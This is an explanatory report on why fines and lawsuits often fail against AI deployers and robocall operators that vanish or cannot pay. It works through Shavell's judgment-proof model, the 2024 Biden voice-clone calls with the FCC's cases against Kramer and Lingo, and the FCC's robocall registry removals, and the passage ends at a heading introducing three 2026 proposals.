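# Enforcing AI rules against short-lived and judgment-proof deployers

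## Why penalties fail against firms that vanish or cannot pay

A deployer is a person or business that uses an AI system or offers it to the public, usually one built on a model that someone else made. AI laws place duties on deployers and penalize breaches after they happen. A regulator may fine the business, a prosecutor may charge its owner, or a victim may sue for damages. These penalties work fairly well against a company with a known address, money in the bank and plans to stay in business. They work much less well against a company that is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court or regulator orders, or against one that its owners can dissolve before an investigation ends. Lawyers and economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Most of the enforcement record comes from other fields, such as telephone fraud, asbestos claims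 and banking, and its lessons apply to AI by analogy.

### From the model to the victim

A small company that sells automated phone calls in cloned voices probably did not train the voice model. The company that developed the model, called the model provider, supplies it through a paid account or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A cloud host runs the software, a phone carrier puts the calls onto the network, and a payment processor collects the customers' money. If the service is an app, an app store distributes it. All of these businesses are "suppliers", meaning anyone whose service the deployer needs. The victim has usually dealt with none of them and may know nothing about the deployer except the phone number displayed for the call.

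Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide this chain into seven stages, running from chip makers, cloud hosts, data suppliers and model developers to deployers, platforms and end users. They consider the deployer's stage one of the most promising to regulate, because deployers work in concrete settings where regulators can observe and measure harm. But they also say that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant who is within a jurisdiction and whom a court can compel to pay damages or serve a sentence. A deployer can fail to meet any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

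Sometimes nobody can find the operator. Malicious users can automate anonymous accounts and route their traffic through foreign servers, which makes tracing a call or an image back to a person expensive or impossible. In other cases investigators know who the operator is, but that person lives and banks in a country whose courts will not help. A judge can still issue a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who took no part in the case, but it is worth little unless the defendant has property that the court can seize. Other operators are easy to find and appear in court, but have no money to pay the penalty when they lose.

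Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. Good identity records help an investigator find the operator, but they do not help collect a fine from an operator who has no money. Several failures can also develop during a single case, since someone who is solvent and living at a known address at the time of the offence can be abroad, with a company that has no assets, by the time of judgment.

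### Limited liability, and companies that end before the case does

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they put into it, but its creditors cannot take their personal property. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* makes a company's debts, "whether arising in contract, tort or otherwise", the company's alone (a tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring somebody). The Act also allows a person to become the sole member of a company without contributing any money, and the fee for filing a certificate of formation is $70. A company can therefore lawfully begin with no assets. The Act protects members and managers only from debts they would owe solely because of those roles, so they can still face claims over what they did themselves. Courts also sometimes hold owners liable for a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the veil.

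*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives a serious argument for the rule, taken from the legal scholar Henry Manne. Without limited liability, the argument goes, every share would put all of an investor's personal assets at risk, so wealthy people would hesitate to make small investments, hold fewer of them, and watch each one more closely. Large public companies with many small shareholders could hardly exist. This argument does not seem to support protecting a one-person company that clones voices, because it has no scattered investors to reassure.

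LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, would go much further and make a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it, liable for its torts. Liability would fall on whoever was in control at the time of the wrongful act, so they could not escape it by selling or closing the company afterwards. To reach foreign owners, the version on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) would require controllers to accept the jurisdiction of US courts as a condition of doing business in the country. This is a proposal for a federal statute, however, and for now the ordinary rule is the one in the Delaware Act.

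A company can also cease to exist while a claim against it is pending. Under the Delaware Code, a company's certificate is cancelled once its owners have dissolved it and finished winding up its affairs. The Code requires a dissolving company to pay its claimants or make reasonable provision for them, but a company with no assets can do neither.

Winning against a company that no longer exists does not produce any money, as a recent asbestos case illustrates. Linda Cook, whose late husband had allegedly breathed in asbestos while working with gaskets, sued several manufacturers in a federal court in Massachusetts. One was Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, which had transferred its operating assets to another company in the same group years before. Reinz dissolved in August 2022, nine months after the suit began. *Delaware Court of Chancery holds canceled entities must have a receiver*, by the law firm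 Reed Smith, reports that the Massachusetts court concluded the company no longer existed. Cook then won a motion against Reinz in that court because the company had no lawyer and could not represent itself, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's 2023 opinion in *In re Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, LLC*.

In September 2022, before either of those rulings, Cook had also asked Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, to undo the cancellation. The court appointed a receiver to look for assets, who found old insurance policies, possible claims for coverage under them, and possible claims against those who had run the company. After more than three years of litigation, the judge, Zurn (2026), in *In re Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, LLC*, let the cancellation stand because Cook had not shown that any of these could compensate claimants. Cook had meanwhile settled with some of the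 other defendants, including Reinz's parent company.

The year before, a creditor of another cancelled Delaware company failed in a similar attempt. According to *Chancery Refuses to Nullify Certificate of Cancellation* (2025), a lawyer's note on that ruling, the company had no assets when it filed its certificate in 2017, and the foreign judgment the creditor wanted to collect was not against the company.

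Neither case involved AI. Reinz was an established firm whose business dated back to a wartime gasket factory, and Zurn found no breach of the Act. A recently formed company running a calling service would, if anything, be easier to close, because a receiver would have fewer records to search.

### What a firm with little to lose will do

Penalties begin to fail before any harm occurs, because an owner who knows that the company cannot pay has less reason to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), the classic account, uses "judgment proof" for anyone who cannot pay all they owe, not only the penniless.

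In Shavell's model, a potential injurer chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as care rises, and an accident causes a loss of *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any accident it causes, a solvent injurer faces that same sum and so chooses that level. An injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000. If such an injurer is indifferent to risk, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so it takes less care, and none at all if its assets are low enough.

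A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that misuse of a voice-cloning service would cause $2,000,000 of harm, and that a precaution costing $60,000, such as a proper check on who the customers are, would reduce the probability of that harm from 10% to 2%.

The precaution is worth buying from society's perspective because it costs $60,000 and reduces the expected harm by $160,000, from $200,000 to $40,000. A firm that could pay the full $2,000,000, and was certain to have to, would buy it for the same reason. A firm with $100,000 in assets would not, because the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $8,000, from $10,000 to $2,000. Even if collection were certain, a firm would need $750,000 at stake to break even, since the precaution lowers the probability of harm by 8 percentage points and 8% of $750,000 is $60,000.

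The same problem distorts the decision to launch the service at all. A carefully run service costs society $100,000, including both the precaution and the remaining harm, so it should launch only if it brings in more than that. The firm with $100,000 in assets will launch the careless version if it brings in more than $10,000. The firm is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses the injurer would never have borne.

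Shavell finds the problem milder under a negligence rule, where a party that took proper care owes nothing. In the example, buying the precaution would then remove the whole 10% risk of paying, so it would be worthwhile for a firm with at least $600,000 at stake. But in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a careless defendant may escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. If courts accept that defence, the firm again saves only 8% of its assets by being careful, and the threshold returns to $750,000.

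All this assumes that a firm that causes harm is always held liable. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan treat the chance of escape as a separate problem, the "disappearing defendant". A shortage of assets caps the payment, whereas a chance of escape reduces the expected payment in proportion. Suppose the authorities have a 25% chance of catching the firm while it still exists and has its money. The $60,000 precaution would then save even a fully solvent firm only $40,000, a quarter of $160,000, so that firm would skip it too.

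| Assets at stake | Chance of having to pay | Expected liability saved by the precaution | Does the firm spend $60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000,000 or more | 100% | $160,000 | Yes |
| $750,000 | 100% | $60,000 | Just breaks even |
| $100,000 | 100% | $8,000 | No |
| $2,000,000 or more | 25% | $40,000 | No |
| $100,000 | 25% | $2,000 | No |

In this simple setting, a firm that can pay only 5% of the damages has the same incentive as a firm with a 5% chance of having to pay in full. The incentives differ when a precaution reduces the size of the harm but not its probability. For example, capping the number of calls a customer can place might cut the damage from $2,000,000 to $400,000. A solvent firm that might escape payment still benefits from the cap, because it would owe less if caught. A firm with only $100,000 would lose everything in either case, so it gains nothing from the cap.

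Shavell assumes that spending on care does not reduce the money available to pay claims. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that when it does, a firm of moderate wealth may even take too much care, because part of what it spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to claimants. This makes no practical difference for a firm as poor as the one in the example, where the threshold drops only from $750,000 to $735,000.

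### Bigger fines, prison and injunctions

Raising the penalty strengthens deterrence for the solvent firm with a 25% chance of being caught. If the total bill were $3,000,000 and the firm could pay it, the expected saving from the precaution would reach $60,000 and the precaution would break even. For the firm with $100,000, a fine of $3,000,000 or even $3 billion has the same effect as a fine of $100,000. A higher penalty may even do some harm, since it gives owners with money in the company a stronger reason to move it out.

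Citing research on crime, Curl and Rozenshtein stress that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. The table supports this for the solvent firm. For the poor firm, though, certainty is not enough either. Raising its chance of being caught from 25% to 100% increases the saving from $2,000 to $8,000, which is still far below the price of the precaution.

Unlike a fine, a prison sentence is no less severe when the company has few assets. Shavell includes criminal liability among the remedies for this reason, but notes that imprisonment is costly for society. In the example, if every harmful incident led to a conviction, the precaution would become worthwhile for an owner who dreaded the sentence as much as losing $650,000 (on top of the company's $100,000), as many people presumably would. With a 25% chance of conviction, the owner would have to dread it as much as losing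 $2,900,000, and it is much less certain that many would. Prosecutors also have to identify a person, get that person into court and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Prison can therefore deter owners whose companies cannot pay, but it does little about operators who are anonymous or abroad.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, doesn't require the defendant to pay anything. It is most useful when the harm repeats, as with a calling campaign or a website that produces fake nude images, because it can prevent further harm even if nobody ever pays for the harm already done. But courts usually issue it after harm has begun, and the sanctions for ignoring it are more fines or jail, which have their usual weaknesses. The people behind the company may also carry on through a successor, a new company that takes over the old one's business.

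### Knowing the customer: the banking model

If the chance of finding the operator matters so much, it makes sense to collect the operator's identity before anything goes wrong. Banks already collect this information from customers under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) describes those rules in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) and takes them as a model for phone companies.

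The American rules for identifying bank customers grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a law against money laundering. Congress added minimum standards in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. A bank must have a written identification programme. Before opening an account for an individual, it collects a name, a date of birth, a physical address and an identification number, which is a taxpayer number for Americans and may be a passport number for foreigners. It must verify these details within a reasonable time after the account opens, using documents or other means, such as checking a credit agency's records or asking other banks for references. It also checks the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists, and it keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

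Besides identifying their customers, banks must run an anti-money-laundering programme with a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits. They must also file reports that are useful to investigators, including reports of suspicious activity. This ongoing monitoring is a large part of the system's value, because a customer with genuine papers can still be a fraudster.

The FCC expects that applying the model to phone companies will keep some scammers off the network and help enforcers identify the rest. The five-year rule looks especially useful against short-lived companies, since the record remains after the customer is gone. However, KYC does not provide money to pay victims, and the name on file may belong to a shell company, which is a registered company that has little or no real business and often exists to hide who is in charge.

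### Four ways to respond

Regulators, prosecutors and legislators have tried four broad responses to such firms. They can pursue the people behind the company, require money in advance, control entry to the business, or act through suppliers.

Enforcers can pursue the people behind a company with personal fines, bans and prosecutions. This helps when the company has no assets but its owner does, or when the owner could be imprisoned, but it depends on finding the owner within a court's jurisdiction.

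Regulators can directly address a firm's inability to pay by requiring a deposit, a bond, insurance or a minimum level of assets before it operates. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also exclude firms that ought to be in business but have few assets. In the worked example, a firm that had to deposit $750,000 of its own money would have just enough at stake to justify the necessary precautions if collection were certain. If the firm had a 25% chance of being caught, the same deposit would justify spending only $15,000 on precautions.

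Registers and licences let a regulator screen firms before they have customers or victims. The regulator can refuse an applicant or strike off a registered firm even if it has no money to pay a fine. But an operator who was going to break the rules anyway may not apply, or may apply again under another name, so a register needs somebody who will refuse to deal with unregistered firms.

That somebody is usually a supplier. A carrier can block calls, a payment processor can stop collecting money, and a model provider can close an account, all without anyone finding the deployer. The law could go further and make suppliers pay, for example by holding them liable for the part of the damage that the deployer cannot cover (residual liability). Shavell's test for extending liability to another party is whether that party has assets of its own at stake and can control what the injurer does. Large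 suppliers will often have the assets, though *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) raises the question of whether even the biggest AI developers could be judgment-proof.

Control is the harder of the test's two parts. A phone carrier sees calling patterns but perhaps not the script, which a model provider may see without seeing the calls. Curl and Rozenshtein add that measures further up the chain are less precise, because the same tool can write both fraudulent and honest emails, and that users can move to less regulated services when a platform tightens its rules. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the maker has no account to close, though the deployer may still need a phone line and a way to get paid.

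## The 2024 Biden voice-clone calls: a caller who refused to pay and a carrier that settled

On the evening of January 21, 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them not to vote in the state's Democratic presidential primary two days later. Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of experience, had arranged the calls. He was the deployer, although he owned none of the technology and relied on several suppliers for it.

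### From a script to 9,581 calls

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer, contains a timeline. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI voice software. The magician sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13, for which Kramer's father paid $150. The script included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and urged voters to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in the general election.

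Kramer wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call. Biden was not on the ballot because of a dispute over the primary's date, and a former chair of the state Democratic Party was helping to run a write-in campaign for him. Kramer found that person's number in campaign finance filings and used it. This practice, known as spoofing, is illegal under federal law when the caller means to defraud or cause harm. The number's real user learned of the calls when strangers began calling back that evening.

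Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to place the calls. He supplied the recording, the list, the number to display and a start time of 6:15 p.m. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence that told people to call the spoofed number if they wanted no more calls. Using equipment from Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership, it had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. Life passed 3,978 of them to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them onto the public phone network.

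A carrier in Lingo's position attaches a digitally signed label, or attestation, to each call to show how far it vouches for the displayed number. An "A" means the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A "B" means it knows the customer but has not verified the number. A "C" means it has no relationship with whoever started the call. Lingo gave all 3,978 calls an A. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which proposed a fine against Lingo, the A rating made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

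An industry group traced the calls to Lingo, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Lingo named Life, and Life named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer in a February 7 reply to a subpoena. Investigators therefore had Kramer's name 17 days after the calls, before the magician went to the press and Kramer publicly took responsibility.

### The voice tool and its maker

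The magician made the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Pindrop, a firm that detects voice fraud, identified the software within days by comparing the audio with samples from more than 100 speech systems. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* that ElevenLabs then suspended the creator's account. Their source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and the company would not discuss specific incidents. ElevenLabs' own detection tool at first gave a 2% chance that the phone recording was synthetic or made with ElevenLabs software. It reached an 84% match only after Pindrop had cleaned up the audio.

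The suspension came too late to affect the calls. ElevenLabs required a credit card for voice cloning, so it presumably had payment details, probably the magician's. According to Kramer, the magician did not know how Kramer would use the recording. A stricter identity check would probably have shown that the customer was real and given ElevenLabs no reason to refuse service.

Blocking the president's voice would have been more useful. At the time, ElevenLabs allowed clones of politicians for obvious parody. By the November election, it had banned political campaigning with its tools and blocked the voices of hundreds of candidates, officials and celebrities, according to its *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024). Even with the voice blocked, a customer could have gone to a competitor. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024)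 described two rival tools with fewer safeguards, one of which had no policy against misleading clones.

### Three cases against Kramer

| Party | Proceeding | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer | FCC fine, September 2024 | $6,000,000 | Kramer refuses to pay |
| Kramer | State criminal trial, June 2025 | Acquittal | None due |
| Kramer | Voters' civil suit, November 2025 | $22,500 and an injunction | Kramer refuses to pay |
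| Lingo | FCC settlement, August 2024 | $1,000,000 and customer checks | Lingo agreed to pay by August 2025 |

The FCC set Kramer's fine at $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled it because the conduct was so serious. Kramer had answered a subpoena and spoken to investigators for more than two hours, but when the FCC sent him the proposed fine, he confirmed receipt by email and offered no defence. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, warned others tempted to flood phones with such calls that "we will find you and you will pay", but the government has so far not collected Kramer's fine.

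New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Eleven of the charges were felonies, each carrying up to seven years in prison, the Laconia Daily Sun reported. Kramer testified that he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, held in defiance of the national party, was a meaningless straw poll. The jury acquitted him, so he also avoided prison, the one penalty that does not depend on a defendant's money.

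The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the calls also sued Kramer and the phone companies. Kramer never answered the complaint. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found that the plaintiffs had served him despite his "apparent efforts to avoid service" and recommended a default judgment of $7,500 for each voter. That sum was $500 under the federal telephone law plus $1,000 under each of two state election laws, all tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. His acquittal did not bar the civil claims because they rested on different statutes and a lower standard of proof.

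The district judge adopted the recommendation in November 2025 and barred Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer replied by email that he would not pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote, according to a report carried by Insurance Journal. He also called the suit a publicity stunt. He has also refused to pay the FCC's fine. There appears to be no public report since then of a payment, of a government suit to collect the fine, or of a motion by the voters to enforce their judgment.

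### How the government collects an FCC fine

The FCC can fine people but cannot seize their money. It proposes a fine, considers any response and may then issue a forfeiture order. Kramer's order, released on September 30, 2024, gave him 30 days to pay. If a fine goes unpaid, the FCC can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which has five years from the order to sue in a federal district court. In Kramer's case, that gives the government until the end of September 2029. A defendant who is sued is entitled to a completely new trial before a jury.

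Recent court rulings have confirmed that the order has little force before that trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house proceedings, because defendants had a right to a jury. AT&T and Verizon then made the same argument against FCC fines of roughly $57 million and $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine, but another upheld Verizon's.

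The Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one on June 4, 2026, but it did so because FCC fines are not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an unpaid fine accrues no interest or penalties. The FCC may not hold the fine against the recipient in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment, and if the Justice Department sues to collect, the FCC's findings have no effect at the jury trial. The Congressional Research Service thinks companies may now be more willing to refuse payment and wait, though the cost of a trial and damage to their reputation will still lead some to pay. It also notes that the Justice Department may decline to sue because it has its own priorities and limited resources.

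On this reasoning, Kramer has not yet disobeyed any binding order by withholding the $6 million. A court has already ordered him to pay the $22,500, however, so the voters can ask for help seizing his property. But that sum is less than 1% of the fine, and the legal work to collect each voter's $7,500 could easily cost more than it brings in.

If the Justice Department sued, it would have good evidence, including Kramer's recorded statement that he acted deliberately. But he may well be judgment-proof against a $6 million fine. The FCC must consider ability to pay when it sets a fine, and Kramer submitted nothing about his. His stated reasons for refusing to pay the $22,500, however, had nothing to do with a lack of money.

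Kramer lived in the United States, acted under his own name and did not hide behind a shell company. Better identity records would have helped little, because investigators found him quickly without them. Enforcement failed at collection, as it had with many earlier robocall fines, and the problem began before anyone had tested whether he had assets to seize.

### Why the carrier settled, and on what terms

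Lingo had more to lose than Kramer, who needed no licence or network of his own to place his calls. On February 6, 2024, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal calls and told every other US carrier that it could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. If they had all done so, Lingo would have had no business left. It responded the next day.

In May the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 verified calls. Lingo settled in August for half of that. Under the consent decree in the FCC's *Order* (2024), it would pay $100,000 within 30 days and three instalments of $300,000 over the following year. Public reports do not confirm that Lingo paid every instalment, but this money would be much easier to collect than Kramer's. Lingo agreed that the penalty became a debt to the government on signing and that a missed instalment would make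 the whole balance due with interest. It also gave up any right to a new trial, and the terms bind any successor company. In return, the FCC agreed not to use the facts it had gathered to question Lingo's fitness to hold its licences, unless new evidence emerged.

Lingo also accepted detailed know-your-customer duties. They cover customers who buy a connection that can carry many calls at once, as Life had. From a business customer, Lingo must obtain:

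- its legal name, place of formation, physical address and a working phone number, with records to support each;
- proof, no more than six months old at the latest order, that it is in good standing where it was formed;
- its federal employer number or business registration number, if it has one;
- the type of goods or services it offers, checked against something like a website or a shopfront;
- the name of the person acting for it and confirmation of that person's authority;
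- confirmation that no court or agency has made a final ruling against it for breaking robocall laws.

Individual customers go through a shorter version of the same checks. A phone company that passes calls to Lingo must supply everything on the list and show that it has a current filing in the FCC's robocall database. Lingo must also confirm that the company has answered recent tracing requests on time, forbids illegal traffic in its contracts and has ways to make its clients and staff follow the robocall rules. Lingo may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls, and it may give an A only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself assigned to the caller. Most of the decree's duties expire after 36 months, in August 2027, but the FCC can add a year for each breach.

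### Would better checks have stopped the calls?

Lingo had a reasonable defence. Life had signed a form in 2021 certifying that it would identify its own customers and verify their right to use the numbers they displayed. Lingo had researched Life in the past and had carried its traffic for 16 years. The industry standard also listed a "business agreement" as one way a carrier might establish a customer's right to a number.

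Simington (2024) voted for the proposed fine but wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards". He argued that the FCC had left those standards to an industry group and was now punishing a carrier for missing a higher standard that the agency had never written down. He wanted the FCC to start writing clear rules immediately, and in 2026 it proposed requiring phone companies generally to check their customers.

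The FCC replied convincingly that a one-page form covering all of Life's future calls proved nothing about this particular number. Lingo's changing account did not help its case either. It first told the FCC that a switch had applied the A labels inadvertently, and later said that they followed from its policy.

The FCC also concluded that proper customer checks would likely have exposed the hoax. That conclusion seems too strong, at least for the checks that Lingo later agreed to. Life was an established company and would presumably have passed most of them. Kramer was a client of Life's sister company, and the decree does not require Lingo to identify its customers' customers.

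The restriction on A labels would have made some difference, because Lingo had not assigned the spoofed number. With a B, the calls could still have gone out, though other carriers would have had more reason to flag or block them. Many of the calls may also have reached the network through other carriers, since the records that the FCC relied on showed Lingo handling only about 42% of them. (Shortly before the FCC announced the proposed fine, Lingo disclosed that it had given an A to 13,235 calls from Life showing that number, which is more than Life had reported in total. The FCC had no time to check this.)

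A single call to the displayed number would have revealed the deception, but a carrier that handles traffic in bulk would need a reason to make that call. Voice Broadcasting was better placed to notice something wrong. It had Kramer's name, the voter list, the spoofed number and the recording, in which the president appeared to discourage his own party's voters from voting. Kramer has said that the company knew nothing of his plan, but someone there had worked on the message closely enough to add a sentence to it. In a 2025 settlement with the League of Women Voters and the other plaintiffs, Voice Broadcasting and Life agreed to adopt a compliance plan to keep similar messages off the phone network.

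## Phone companies that return under new names: the US robocall registry

Lingo responded within a day when it risked having other carriers refuse its calls. The FCC can put similar pressure on any phone company through its Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register that opened in April 2021. A carrier may accept calls directly from another provider only if that provider has a filing in the database. If the FCC removes the filing, carriers have two business days to stop taking the provider's calls, apart from emergency calls. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025), a note by the law firm Wiley, describes a removed provider as "effectively disconnected from the U.S. phone network". Removal works without the FCC having to collect any money or go through the jury trial that precedes payment of its fines.

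The register covers phone companies but not their customers, so Steve Kramer would not have had to file anything before arranging the Biden calls. The FCC believes that some dialling platforms and call centres count as phone companies for this purpose, and these might include businesses like the one he hired. Nearly all of the record concerns ordinary robocalls, and it applies to AI deployers only by analogy.

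### What a phone company has to file

A 2019 law, the TRACED Act, required phone companies to adopt signed caller ID, the system of A, B and C labels that Lingo misused. Companies that got extra time had to describe what they would do about robocalls in the meantime, and the FCC set up the database to hold those descriptions. The FCC later required filings from companies that bring foreign calls into the country and from those that only pass calls along. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a July notice proposing new rules, the database now holds over 11,000 filings.

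A filing identifies the business, names at least one human being who runs or owns it, describes the company's role in carrying calls, and includes a plan for keeping illegal robocalls off its network. An officer signs it under penalty of perjury. The company must update it within 10 business days of any change and confirm it every year by March 1.

Every filer also promises to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. A call often passes through several companies, and the last one may know only which company handed it the call. To trace a suspicious call, an industry group asks the company that delivered it where it came from, then asks the company named in the answer, and so on back to the caller. Signed caller ID can shorten the search because the signature shows which company vouched for the call. If one company in the chain does not answer, the trail may stop there, so a small firm that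 ignores requests can be useful to illegal callers even if it has no direct dealings with them.

This kind of registration is a loose form of licensing. A licensing authority examines applicants before they open for business, whereas the FCC has often discovered only afterwards that a filing was worthless. One company submitted an unrelated tax document in place of its robocall plan, and another filled in its form with the personal details of someone unconnected to it. Both filings stayed in the database until the FCC removed them.

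The FCC also found that 6,689 filings claimed full or partial use of signed caller ID, but only 2,143 companies were on the official list of those authorized to sign calls. Related companies sharing credentials could explain part of the gap, and the FCC has asked whether any do. Even so, carriers would be unwise to treat a registry listing as proof that anyone has checked the company's claims.

### Fines imposed and fines collected

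The record on fines makes removal look more attractive. In March 2019 the Wall Street Journal, citing government records, reported that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in fines since 2015 for robocalls and related telemarketing violations. The government had collected $6,790 of that, or about three cents for every thousand dollars.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that also pursues telemarketers, had done better. It had collected $121 million, about 8% of the $1.5 billion in judgments it had won since 2004. One likely reason is that the FTC brings such cases in court, where it can ask a judge to freeze a defendant's assets early on. The FCC has to wait for the Justice Department to sue over an unpaid fine, and by then the money may be gone.

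The FCC's fines got larger after 2019. In March 2021 it fined two Texas telemarketers $225 million over roughly a billion calls. In August 2023 it fined an international network almost $300 million over more than five billion calls made in three months. Both fines are much larger than Kramer's unpaid one. There appears to be no public report that the government has collected a substantial part of either.

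These totals don't show how many of the callers were judgment-proof, since some may have had money that nobody tried to collect. But removal can deter even a firm that could never pay a fine, because it needs access to the phone network as much as a rich firm does.

### More than 1,400 removals

The FCC used this power sparingly until 2025. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 providers to correct deficient filings or explain why they should stay in the database. In August 2025 it removed more than half that number in two orders.

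| Date of removal | Providers removed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 6, 2025 | 185 | Deficient filings, plus an appearance in at least one traceback |
| August 25, 2025 | 1,203 | Filings that lacked required information |
| Reported September 3, 2026 | 14 | Failure to respond or to fix filings |
| November 13, 2026 | 8 | Failure to answer repeated traceback requests |

The August 6 group had the clearest connection to illegal calls. The FCC (2025) said these companies had apparently taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigators. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Bars More Than 1,200 Providers for Robocall Rule Violations* reported that all the companies in the much larger group removed on August 25 had received a final warning when the FCC removed the first 185.

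Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* that the FCC counts more than 1,400 removals since January 2025. The two August orders account for 1,388 of them. Most of the removals were therefore for missing paperwork, and some of those companies may have carried few or no illegal calls. Removing such filings still has some value, because an abandoned or empty filing gives carriers no useful information and someone else might later use it as cover.

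Removals since then have been fewer and more targeted. TCPAWorld's *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers* (2026) reported the 14 removals in September. In October the FCC told carriers to block Digital Solutions, which had failed to deal with suspected illegal robocalls or correct its filing (Keith, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*, 2026). The same month it banned Mexico IP Phone for what D'Attaray's *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (2026) called deceptive and illegal methods. The FCC had earlier accused that company of submitting a falsified authorization to obtain phone numbers.

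The process can be slow, however. For an ordinary deficiency, the FCC writes to the provider, then issues an order giving it 14 days to fix or defend the filing, and only then removes the filing. If the FCC considers a violation wilful, it can remove the filing after one notice and 10 days. Digital Solutions received a letter about its filing on April 2, 2026, six months before the blocking order.

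Advantage Investors, one of the eight providers removed in November, lasted longer. According to an earlier FCC order, it had certified in 2023 that it would answer traceback requests. In August 2025 the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, a group of state attorneys general, warned it about its failures to comply with the database or traceback rules (*State AG Task Force NOTICE Letter to Advantage Investors*, 2025). The FCC removed it 15 months later.

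Delays like these matter because robocalls go out so quickly. The Biden calls were over in less than an hour, so even a two-day deadline would have come too late. Removal is better suited to companies that carry illegal traffic week after week, though its effect on them depends on how easily they can get back into the registry.

### How removed companies come back

A removed provider may not file again without the consent of two FCC bureaus, but the people behind it can still form a successor company and file as a new provider.

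In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two earlier companies that had each received a cease-and-desist letter. The three companies had different names but shared personnel, internet addresses and customers, and they kept routing illegal traffic. The letters were addressed to the companies, and the people running them apparently found it easier to switch to a new company than to find new customers.

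The FCC also suspects that some people prepare a replacement in advance through "dummy filings", placeholder entries that do not belong to any operating provider. When the FCC removes a company, its owners could resume calling under the name on the placeholder. Vendors also advertise packages, at about $2,000, that set up a company with the registrations it needs. Forming a company is cheap, so most of the price presumably covers the telephone paperwork and the convenience.

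The price of re-entry limits how much removal can deter. A company that expected to lose its business for good might spend a lot on checking its customers. If its owners can replace it for $2,000, they risk only that sum and the earnings they would lose while switching. In the earlier worked example, where a precaution cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 2%, a threatened loss of $2,000 would justify spending only $160 on the precaution, even if harm always led to removal. A placeholder filing also reduces the lost earnings, because the owners can switch almost at once.

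Other methods make a company harder to recognize. The FCC believes that some foreign providers rent a server or share an address in the United States to look domestic and attract less scrutiny. Providers can also delete their own filings, which the FCC fears may help them avoid enforcement. Both deleted and removed filings disappear from public view, so a carrier checking whether a new customer resembles a banned one may have little to compare it with.

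### Three proposals from 2026

The FCC proposed three sets of changes in 2026. The April proposal concerns callers, the May proposal the companies that pass their calls along, and the July proposal the database.

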